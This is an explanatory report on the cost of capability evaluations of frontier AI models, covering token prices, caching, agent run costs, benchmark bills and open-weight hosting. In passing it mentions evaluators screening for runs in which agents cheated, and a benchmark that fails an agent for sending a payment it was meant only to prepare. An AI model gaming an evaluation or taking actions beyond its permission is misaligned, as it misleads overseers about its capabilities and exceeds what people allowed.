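# What It Costs to Run Capability Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

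## What does an evaluator pay for when it tests a frontier model?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Government institutes, non-profit organisations, paid testing firms and model developers run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The results inform decisions about risk, such as whether a developer should release a model and what safeguards it needs first. For years the usual test was a list of questions with known answers. Evaluators now often give a model a computer and a long task and leave it to work alone for hours, which costs much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that cost has begun to limit who can test these models.

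A question-and-answer test is cheap because each item needs only one call to the model. The evaluator's program sends a question, the model returns an answer, and the program checks it against a key. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, and they charge more for output than for input. Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At those prices, a thousand questions of 500 tokens each, with answers of 1,000 tokens, cost $44.

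An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it takes an action with a tool, gets the result and chooses the next action. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on 500 real software problems. Each problem took, on average, about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning question.

### One run from start to finish

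A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026), for example, tests agents in the finance office of a fictional construction company. One task is to code an invoice, which means booking it to the right job and cost category. This involves four programs: a document store, a project-management system, an accounting package and email.

Before the run, the test software starts fresh mock copies of the four programs and saves a snapshot of their contents. The scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, then sends the model the task, some standing rules and a description of every tool. The model responds with a request for an action, such as opening a document. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the request and its result to the record of the run, and sends the whole record back to the model, which then requests its next action. The cycle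 repeats until the model stops or hits a limit. Srivastava limits the number of steps. Many evaluators instead set a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens an agent may use in one run, but it is hard to decide how large the budget should be for long tasks.

To score the run, the software takes a second snapshot and compares it with the first. The differences must include every change the task calls for and none on a forbidden list. An agent may prepare a payment for a human to approve, but it fails if it sends the payment, even when the payment is correct.

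A serious evaluation involves many runs, with human work before and after them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine at METR, a non-profit evaluator. Staff first try the model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then launch six runs on every task in the main set, roughly a thousand runs in all. Software and people check the results for runs in which the agent cheated, and several reviewers settle the doubtful ones. The runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewing is slow.

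### The cost identity

All of this fits into one line of arithmetic:

> total cost = (tasks × runs per task × cost per run) + hardware + grading + staff time + cost of building the tests

Evaluators run each task more than once because an agent rarely does the same thing twice, so a single attempt is weak evidence. The cost per run is an average, and individual runs can vary widely. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

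Hardware means the machines the agent works on. For ordinary office or programming tasks, they cost very little. Anthropic's hosted agent service, for instance, charges 8 cents per hour of running time on top of the tokens. Hardware becomes expensive when the task involves training a model, or when the evaluator runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on its own chips. In the second case, the evaluator pays for hardware instead of tokens.

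Grading costs almost nothing when a program can compare two snapshots, but it becomes a significant expense when a judge has to read the work. In PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce published research papers, Hugging Face puts the model calls at about $400 per paper with o1, an older OpenAI model, and another $66 per paper for a second model to grade the attempt. The last two terms are the cost of human work. People have to write the tasks and prove that they are solvable, and the evaluator often hires skilled workers to attempt them to find out how hard they are. The evaluator pays to build the tasks once and can spread that cost over every model it tests for as long as the tasks stay useful.

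The cost of a run breaks down further:

> cost per run = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed on an earlier call and kept, and providers sell it at a steep discount known as prompt caching. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, use the same breakdown with one more term, because storing fresh text in the cache usually carries a small surcharge. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the two companies' price lists, gave these rates in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

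| Model | Fresh input | Fresh input, stored in cache | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |

### Why a long run costs so much

The model keeps no memory between calls. Whatever it needs to know about its earlier work, the scaffold has to send again, and the record gets longer with every step. Suppose the first message has *s* tokens and each step adds *g* more. Step 1 sends *s*, step 2 sends *s* + *g*, step 3 sends *s* + 2*g*. Over *N* steps the total input comes to

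> *N* × *s* + *g* × *N*(*N* − 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. In a long run it is much larger than the first, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the input.

Realistic values are easy to find. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of 4,265 working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, reports that when the record grew, it grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step on average. Park and colleagues counted nearly 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code's opening message, before any task. So take 10,000 tokens at the start, 2,000 more per step, and 500 tokens of output per step (which count towards the 2,000). At the list prices of Claude Fable 5.2, one run then costs:

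| Steps | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached bill that is re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $24.60 | $2.65 | 21% |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $89.20 | $6.22 | 34% |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $338.40 | $16.36 | 51% |

Only 408,000 of the 41.8 million input tokens in the longest run are new. The other 99% are repeats, so caching greatly reduces the cost. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one company, found a similar pattern in real use, where 99.3% of the prompt tokens the company's coding agents sent to a Claude Opus model came from the cache. It estimated that caching cut the bill by 88.6%.

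Caching shrinks the square term but doesn't remove it, so re-reading still dominates the cost of a run with enough steps. It made up 59.5% of all spending in the *TraceLab* sessions, compared with 11.2% for output, even though output tokens are by far the most expensive. Park and colleagues found shares as high as 73% in the longest sessions. In *expensively quadratic*, the software company exe.dev calculated that one conversation cost $12.93 in total, with re-reading accounting for 87% of that by the end.

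exe.dev also adds a useful correction. Strictly, the cost of re-reading follows the length of the record times the number of calls, and the square appears only because the record tends to grow at a steady pace. An agent that opens five files in one step pays for one re-reading, and an agent that opens them one at a time pays for five. Park and colleagues saw how far this can go: among sessions with records of similar length, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much.

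The price of cached tokens and the lifetime of the cache can both substantially change an evaluator's bill. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have identical prices for fresh input and output, yet the 200-step run above would cost $24.64 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $16.36 on Fable, because OpenAI charges 40 cents for a million cached tokens and Anthropic charges 20. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh input, as they still do on most of Anthropic's older models, the run would cost about $41. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. If an agent starts a slow command near the end of that run and waits ten minutes for the result, the provider has to process the whole record again, which adds about $4, or a quarter of the run's original cost. A cache that lasts an hour avoids this, but storing text in it costs twice the price of fresh input.

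The growth stops when the scaffold shortens the record, usually by having the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. This happened at least once in 9.7% of the *TraceLab* sessions. If the 200-step run went back to 10,000 tokens at the halfway point, its total input would fall from 41.8 to 21.8 million tokens. That would save $160 without caching. With caching, it would save about $4, minus the cost of writing the summary. As *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out, the largest single prompt and the sum of all prompts are different quantities, so capping the length of the record does not cap the total cost. An agent can keep taking steps under the cap until its budget runs out.

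Shortening the prompt can even raise the cost. The cache works only while each new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so after a deletion in the middle, the provider must process everything that follows it again at full price. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the scaffold deletes 1,000 tokens followed by 5,000 more. If cached text costs a tenth of the fresh price, the deletion pays for itself only after 45 further calls. They also tested a common method, hiding all but the ten latest tool results, on two open-weight models. It lowered the cost by 19% and 25% when cached text had no discount, but raised it by 116% and 87% when cached text cost a tenth of the fresh price.

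### One real bill

In a small test reported in CFAgentBench, Srivastava ran 40 tasks five times each on DeepSeek-V3.1, an inexpensive open-weight model. The 200 runs used roughly 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, so about 97% of the tokens were input. The model calls cost $2.98, or about 1.5 cents per run. The agent succeeded in 67% of its attempts, so the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded) was about two cents.

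Srivastava then priced the same tokens on Claude Opus 4.8, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The input would cost $49.50 and the output $7.50, for a total of $57, nineteen times the DeepSeek bill. On Claude Fable 5.2 the total would be about $91. These figures leave out caching. If nine tenths of the input came from the cache, the Opus 4.8 bill would drop to about $18.

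The bigger weakness in such a conversion is that it assumes another model would use the same number of tokens, which is probably wrong. The three models that Srivastava ran averaged 51,000, 24,000 and 13,000 tokens per run on identical tasks, and a model that reasons at length before each action would add output tokens, which have the highest price on the list.

Even the expensive version is cheap, mostly because the runs are short. An average run took in about 50,000 tokens, while the 100-step run in the table above takes in more than 200 times as many. Hardware and grading also cost almost nothing here, because the office programs are simple imitations and a script does the scoring. The labour went into building the benchmark, and the $2.98 covers none of that work. Srivastava wrote specifications for 1,014 tasks, but the main results rest on the 40 that had a working automatic grader and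 a reference solution proving the task was solvable.

### List price, price paid and cost of serving

Every dollar figure so far, apart from the DeepSeek bill and exe.dev's conversation, is calculated from developers' published prices. An evaluator may pay less or more. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batches of requests that can wait. This discount suits question-and-answer tests, where the evaluator can send every question at once, but not agents, because each step has to wait for the result of the previous one. Anthropic doesn't offer it on its hosted agent sessions. OpenAI takes 30% off background requests on some models if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours for each answer, but a run of 100 steps could then last more than eight days. Large customers may negotiate discounts, and some evaluators get free access from the developer. Some options raise the price.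 Anthropic adds 10% for processing that stays inside the United States and charges double for faster answers from Fable 5.2.

The cost of serving the model, meaning what the developer spends on chips and power to answer the calls, currently seems to be far below the list price. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026, and Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlighted an 85% margin. According to 许's Chinese-language *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis read this figure as the gross margin on inference (running models for customers), which is separate from a 41% margin on computing and from the company's overall profit. Taken at face value, an 85% margin means that Anthropic spends about 15 cents to serve each dollar of revenue, so the 200-step run with a list price of $16.36 would cost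 it around $2.50. This estimate is rough because the margin averages over all models and customers, some of whom pay less than list price.

The gap between price and cost can also change quickly. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) put Anthropic's margin at −94% in 2024, when the company spent nearly two dollars for each dollar it took in, and at about +40% in 2025. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the margin clearly rose. Competition pushes margins down, and The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* describes how OpenAI has undercut Anthropic to win over large customers. An evaluator's bill can therefore change from one year to the next because of a commercial decision, even if the test needs the same amount of computation.

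When a developer tests its own model on spare chips, it pays only the cost of serving the model, so testing is very cheap. If customers would have bought the same computing time, the test costs the developer the revenue it gave up, which is closer to the list price.

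## How much does one pass through a test cost, in tokens and GPU hours?

Price lists give only an estimate of a test's cost, but some research groups have published what they spent. The largest public set of these figures comes from a project led at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine public tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used more than 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per run.

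A single run is weak evidence about a model, so the more useful unit is the full pass, meaning one run on every task in the test. Each pass produces one score for one model in one scaffold. The project made 186 passes at an average of about $215 each. Hugging Face cites an independent repetition that cost $46,000 for 242 passes, or $190 each, so the average seems reliable.

The number of tasks is a poor guide to the cost of a pass. USACO has 307 programming contest problems, more than any of the other eight tests, yet its average pass cost $79, or 26 cents per problem. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, all real bugs in existing software, and its average pass cost $326, or about $6.50 per task. The cheapest test was ScienceAgentBench, with 102 data-analysis tasks at $13 a pass, and the most expensive was Online Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on live websites at $452. Kapoor and colleagues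 never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. They also spent about $1,000 on a scaffold for the customer-service test before discovering that the scaffold's built-in examples came from the test itself, which made the scores worthless.

The range within a single test is much wider. GAIA has 165 questions that an assistant can answer only by searching the web, reading files and combining what it finds. The cheapest pass in the paper cost $7.80 and the most expensive $1,686. By April 2026, according to Hugging Face, the project's online leaderboard listed a $2,829 GAIA pass by OpenAI's o3. That pass scored 28.5%, less than the $7.80 one.

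### Some of the published bills are wrong

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used the leaderboard's token records to recalculate the cost of 333 passes at uniform prices. The published and recalculated costs agreed for the typical pass. For one pass in twenty, though, the published cost was at least five times the recalculated one, and the largest ratio was 11.7.

They found two main causes. In two passes with Anthropic models, the records look as if the software counted cached tokens twice. One of these is the most expensive SWE-bench Verified Mini pass in the paper, which Kapoor and colleagues list at $1,790 and Srinivasan and Menzies put at $180. The other cause is that the leaderboard still showed 16 o3 passes at the old price after OpenAI had cut it by 80%. If the $2,829 GAIA pass is one of them, it would cost about $566 at the later price, and the most expensive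 GAIA pass would again be the $1,686 one.

Dollar figures go out of date when token prices fall. The software behind *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for AI research assistants, calculates every cost from a frozen copy of the price list. This keeps old and new entries comparable, but the figures gradually drift from what a new pass would cost. A record of the tokens used, split into uncached input, cached input and output, stays useful for longer because anyone can reprice it.

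### Why the same test can cost 200 times as much

The cost of a run depends on the model's price, the scaffold's design and how much work the agent may do, and these effects multiply. For example, Kapoor and colleagues ran several models on GAIA in two scaffolds, a simple general-purpose agent and Open Deep Research, which was built for web research.

The $7.80 pass used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, in the general-purpose scaffold, and scored 32.7%. Claude Opus 4 in the same scaffold cost 35 times as much, $273, and scored slightly lower, at 30.3%. Moving Opus 4 to Open Deep Research raised the cost another sixfold, to $1,686, and nearly doubled the score, to 57.6%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 58.2% in the general-purpose scaffold for $73.

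Model price is the easiest of the three factors to see. When the project ran its tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents. But in Open Deep Research, the GAIA pass with Opus 4.1 cost only 69 times as much as the one with Gemini, which implies that Opus used fewer than half as many tokens.

A newer test, OSWorld-Pro, shows the effect of price clearly because two models did nearly the same amount of work on it. An agent works through 305 long tasks on a computer desktop by looking at screenshots and operating the mouse and keyboard. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test with several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The largest, Sol, averaged 53 steps and 40,000 output tokens per task and completed 74.8% of the tasks. The smallest, Luna, averaged 60 steps and 41,000 output tokens and completed 74.4%. Sol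 cost $9.56 per task and Luna cost 51 cents, so a pass costs about $2,900 with Sol and $156 with Luna.

The pass with Luna costs less than grading it. Wang and colleagues used a second model as a judge to check every step of every run, and the most accurate version of this judge cost about $250 for the whole set of tasks.

The scaffold can affect the cost as much as the model does. Hugging Face describes Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent setups, in which the most expensive setup cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. The Princeton data contain similar differences. In SciCode, one of the nine tests, models write programs to solve 65 scientific problems. Running DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, cost 79 cents with a simple scaffold that just prompted it for the answer, and $52, or 66 times as much, with a scaffold that gave it tools. The model solved two problems with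 the simple scaffold and none with the one that gave it tools.

The third factor is how long the agent may think and how many steps it may take. Most developers offer a "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much text a model generates for itself before it acts. In Open Deep Research, raising o4-mini from low to high effort increased the cost of a GAIA pass from $81 to $185 and the score from 47.9% to 55.8%. In the general-purpose scaffold, the same change lowered both the cost and the score slightly. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a setting will have the same effect in another scaffold.

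Harder tasks also tend to cost more, because agents often keep working on tasks they will fail. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 passes on 48 of the SWE-bench Verified Mini tasks. Twenty of these tasks were each solved in fewer than 30% of passes. An attempt at one of those 20 cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a task of medium difficulty, and together they accounted for about 55% of the total cost.

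### When more money buys no more accuracy

Kapoor and colleagues found that on eight of nine tests, a cheaper option did at least as well as the most expensive pass. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40.0% of the tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42.3% for $171. On SciCode, o4-mini without tools solved six problems for $1.74, while o3 with tools solved six for $111 and Claude Opus 4.1 with tools solved five for $625. In 21 of 36 comparisons of the same model and scaffold at two levels of reasoning effort, the higher level gave an equal or lower score.

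On six of the nine tests, the passes that used more tokens tended to score higher, and the jump on GAIA from 30.3% to 57.6% came from a scaffold that cost six times as much. Many of the comparisons rest on only a few dozen tasks. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the best pass cost $171 after the recount and scored 14.6 percentage points higher than one that cost $34, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated that 48 tasks are too few to show that the gap is real.

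A company choosing a product can use the cheapest setup that works, but an evaluator assessing risk wants to know the most that a model can do. A cheap setup may understate that, as the general-purpose scaffold did with Opus 4 on GAIA. Nobody knows in advance which expensive setup will raise the score, so a careful evaluator has to try several and pay for several passes to get one score.

### A pass on a frontier model in late 2026

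The Princeton project tested models from 2025 on fairly short tasks, and a more recent set of tests cost much more. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the cost of twelve passes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best pass on the standard setup scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while the best pass on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models scored 99.9% and cost $18,817.

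The two setups differ mainly in what the model keeps between steps. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. On games that Astra solved under both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, presumably because the model no longer had to rediscover what it had already worked out.

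Astra also cost less to run at the highest reasoning effort than with reasoning turned off. The standard pass cost $26,098 at the highest effort and $49,791 with reasoning off, when it scored only 35.2%. With the adapted setup, the cost rose less, from $17,332 at the highest effort to $23,457 with reasoning off. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that plans well probably finishes a game in fewer moves, and every extra move means sending the record again. Medium effort on the standard setup cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, so an evaluator who chose it to save money would have paid 84% more than at the highest effort for a much lower score.

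All twelve passes together cost about $358,500, nine times as much as the whole Princeton project. Each one exceeded the $10,000 limit that the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* set for the systems it displays. Less than a year earlier, in December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model cost $2.20 per task on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of static puzzles, or about $264 for a set of 120. The two tests are too different to show how fast prices rose, but the comparison does show how much an interactive test adds to the cost.

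Bills of this size also exceed account spending limits. When Kapoor and colleagues did their work, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in the highest tier, and spending more required special approval.

Even with current models, whether a pass is expensive still depends on the test. On OSWorld-Pro, which also dates from September 2026, a pass costs about $1,020 with Claude Opus 5, which completed 75.7% of the tasks, and about $1,710 with Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 77.7%. Both agents worked for dozens of steps on each task. Scoring a new frontier model can therefore cost anything from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, depending on the test and the setup.

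### Tests in which the agent trains models

Some evaluations measure whether an AI system can do AI research, since a model that speeds up the development of its successors would be a risk in itself. The agent has to train models during the test, so the evaluator rents GPUs, the chips used for training, by the hour. Hugging Face assumed hourly prices of $2.50 for an Nvidia H100 and $1.50 for an A10, a smaller and older chip.

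METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven research-engineering problems, and the agent gets up to eight hours on each, with one to six H100s. At eight hours each, a pass would take 56 H100-hours if every problem needed one chip and 336 if every problem needed six. At $2.50 an hour, that is $140 to $840, excluding tokens. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives about $123 per task for RE-Bench, which seems to be the cost of the model calls. Seven tasks would then add about $860, for a total of roughly $1,000 to $1,700.

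MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Each attempt may last 24 hours on one A10 GPU, so a pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours and costs $2,700. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass, which brought the total to about $5,500. At the November 2026 list price of Claude Fable 5.2, the same tokens would cost $1,620 without caching. If the GPU cost stayed the same, it would make up more than 60% of the total, compared with about half in 2024.

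In PaperBench (2025), the proportions are reversed, with model calls and grading making up nearly all of the roughly $9,500 cost of a pass. The agent gets 12 hours on an A10 to reproduce each of 20 papers, which comes to 240 GPU-hours, or $360. OpenAI also made a version in which the agent writes the code but doesn't have to run it. This halved the cost of the model calls, cut grading to $10 per paper and brought a pass down to about $4,200. However, a score for unexecuted code doesn't show whether the agent can get an experiment to work.

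Newer tests are designed to limit cost. To build ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues collected 1,387 recent conference papers, discarded those whose experiments needed more than a modest GPU with 24 GB of memory, and ended up with five. For each paper, the agent gets the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper improved on, and has to find a better method. One attempt takes 12 to 24 hours and has a token budget of $10 to $20. A pass includes three attempts per paper and takes 180 to 360 GPU-hours. Hugging Face estimates that it costs $540 to $1,260.

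That money paid for 15 attempts by an agent running on GPT-5. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. One attempt improved on the older methods, and it also beat the original paper's solution, which had received special recognition at a leading conference. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, so more than half of the rented time in a 24-hour attempt brought no further improvement. A shorter limit would have saved money here, but a better agent might have made use of the extra hours.

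Evaluators can also spend far more on each attempt. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) mentions an experiment that gave each research agent six days and a budget of $3,000, which is more than an entire pass through ResearchGym costs. The agents read the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, which reviewers rejected.

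The table compares these costs. Where a source gives only the cost per task, the total is that cost multiplied by the number of tasks.

| Test | What one pass means | Tokens or GPU hours | Dollars | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 research questions | up to 15.6 million output tokens | $7.80–$1,686 | 2025 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on live websites | up to 46.6 million output tokens | $5–$1,610 | 2025 |
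| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software faults | up to 7.3 million output tokens | $4–$1,790 as published (top figure recounted at $180) | 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 | – | about $264 | December 2025 |
| OSWorld-Pro | 305 desktop tasks | 2–38 million output tokens | $46–$2,916, plus up to $250 for grading | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | one set of games, GPT-6 Astra | – | $17,332–$49,791 | September 2026 |
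| RE-Bench | 7 problems, up to 8 hours each | 56–336 H100-hours | $140–$840 for chips, about $860 for tokens | 2024 design |
| MLE-bench | 75 competitions, 24 hours each | 1,800 A10-hours and 142.5 million tokens | about $5,500 | 2024 design |
| PaperBench | 20 papers, 12 hours each | 240 A10-hours | about $9,500 | 2025 design |
| ResearchGym | 5 papers, three attempts each | 180–360 GPU-hours | $540–$1,260 | 2026 |

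### Hosting an open-weight model

An evaluator testing an open-weight model can either buy tokens from a company that serves the model or rent chips to run it. The choice depends on how many chips the model needs and how busy the evaluator can keep them.

The number of chips needed depends on the model's size. Kimi K3, the largest model that Wang and colleagues tested, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, the model fills 2,800 GB of memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so the parameters alone need 35 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the evaluator would rent five servers, or 40 chips, and use the spare memory for records of runs in progress. At $2.50 per chip per hour, this costs $100 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to three servers and $60 an hour, but the rounding can change how the model behaves.

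The tokens for one OSWorld-Pro task with Kimi K3 cost $5.51, so a pass costs about $1,680. Renting 40 chips instead is cheaper only if the pass finishes within 17 hours.

Renting chips by the hour costs less than buying tokens only if enough runs share the chips. Kimi K3 generated about 126,000 output tokens per task. Assuming each run gets 30 tokens per second, and ignoring the time the model needs to read its input and the desktop needs to respond, one task takes 70 minutes. Running the 305 tasks one after another would take about 355 hours and cost $35,500 at $100 an hour, or 21 times the price of the tokens. If running tasks in parallel didn't slow them down, 21 runs at once would cost the same as the tokens, and 50 at once would finish the pass in seven hours for about $710.

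Smaller models need fewer simultaneous runs before hosting becomes cheaper. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next has 125 billion parameters and fits on two H100s, which together rent for $5 an hour. The tokens for a pass cost about $61, enough to rent the GPUs for 12 hours. On the same assumptions, hosting would be cheaper with seven runs at once. But the evaluator can save at most $61 on a pass, and an engineer's time to set up the servers would easily cost more. The smaller model also completed more of the tasks, 55.1% against the large model's 39.3%.

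These figures assume that the chips are always in use. Rented chips cost the same when idle, and an evaluation has many idle hours while staff repair tasks and check results. METR's routine takes one to two weeks, and keeping 40 H100s for one week costs $16,800, ten times the price of buying the tokens. Shutting the servers down between batches avoids most of the idle cost, and running several tests in a row spreads the setup over all of them. The break-even times also depend on the rental price, and would all halve if an H100 cost $5 an hour.

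For a single test, buying tokens is usually cheaper and simpler than hosting the model. Hosting saves money when an evaluator has thousands of runs ready and can keep dozens going at once.

Evaluators who host a model on their own servers also know exactly which model they have tested, which is a reason to host unrelated to price. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which serves open-weight models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day the new version came out, so passes from before and after that day tested different models. They also found that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many such companies, could by default send one call to a copy with eight-bit parameters and the next to a copy with four-bit parameters.

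## How does the cost grow as tasks get longer?

Longer tasks cost more to test because an agent needs more tokens to finish them. The evaluator also has to set a larger token budget, and an agent that never succeeds may use up all of it. In two studies published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, agents kept solving additional tasks at budgets far above the usual ones.

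### Fifty million tokens per run

AISI carried out the March study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with Irregular, a firm that also tests models on cybersecurity. Each organisation let models work on a subset of its private tasks for much longer than usual, up to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular. Some of the models were released in November 2025 and others earlier. The software condensed the agents' records when they grew long so that the agents could keep working.

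Larger budgets raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget productively. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't do those tasks.

Single runs were still affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run, so a run that used its whole budget cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. The average was probably much lower than the maximum because many runs ended early. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for medium and most hard tasks, and approached $100 for a few of the hardest.

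The total cost of such runs grows with the number of tasks and the number of runs per task. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run. Those 535 runs would cost $5,350 per model at AISI's average of $10 per run, or $32,100 if every run cost $60.

### Tokens against human working time

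The later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, plots the fewest tokens with which any agent solved each task against the time a skilled person would need. The data cover 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models from 2023 to 2025, and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, attempted by 11 models from April 2025 to April 2026.

The points follow a power law:

> tokens needed = constant × (human time)^*b*, with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0

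A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *b* is 1.0, and about 1.6 times as many if *b* is 0.7. A task 40 times longer needs about 13 to 40 times as many (40^0.7 to 40^1.0). An agent that needs one million tokens for an hour's work would need about 13 to 40 million for a 40-hour week.

The cost grows more slowly than the square law for re-reading might suggest, because the scaffold keeps condensing the record during a long run. Each step then costs roughly the same, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per task, relies on the same reasoning. It counts cached and fresh tokens together because a ceiling on each step's input makes the two totals proportional.

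An exponent of 1.0 means that the agent's cost stays a constant fraction of the human's as tasks get longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that this happens if agents and people both need proportionally more work for bigger tasks. With an exponent of 0.7, the agent would cost about a third as much per hour of human work on a task 40 times longer.

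AISI also gives a rounder version of the result: thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. This version implies much faster growth than the fitted exponent:

| Human time | Tokens relative to a one-minute task, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 | Rounder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 times | 60 times | about 1,000 times |
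| 40-hour week | 232 times | 2,400 times | about 1,000,000 times |

Taken literally, the rounder version implies an exponent of about 1.7 to 1.9. It agrees with the fitted exponent only if that exponent is 1.0 and "thousands" means more than 400,000 tokens for a one-minute task. The fitted exponent is the better guide to how costs scale because it comes from the 289 plotted tasks. Results from one long task also support it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the fitted exponent, doubling the length to a working week would raise that minimum to between 49 and 60 million tokens, far below a billion.

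Even the fitted law is a rough planning tool, because the points scatter widely around the line and AISI has tested it only on software and cybersecurity. Human times are uncertain too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that people had attempted just over a third of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite under timed conditions, and that experts estimated the times for the rest.

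The method may also make long tasks look cheaper than they are. It uses the cheapest successful run by any model, while an evaluator has to pay for ordinary runs and failures. The plot also leaves out tasks that no agent has solved. If some long tasks remain unsolved because nobody has allowed enough tokens, the true line is steeper than the fitted one.

### MirrorCode and the billion-token run

Few tests let agents work on tasks that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched one called *MirrorCode* with METR in June 2026. It uses 25 existing programs, and an agent has to rebuild each one without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read the documentation and try example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent has never seen.

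Many software tests limit spending to about $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). MirrorCode originally allowed a billion tokens per run on its small and medium programs. A run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and took 19 days.

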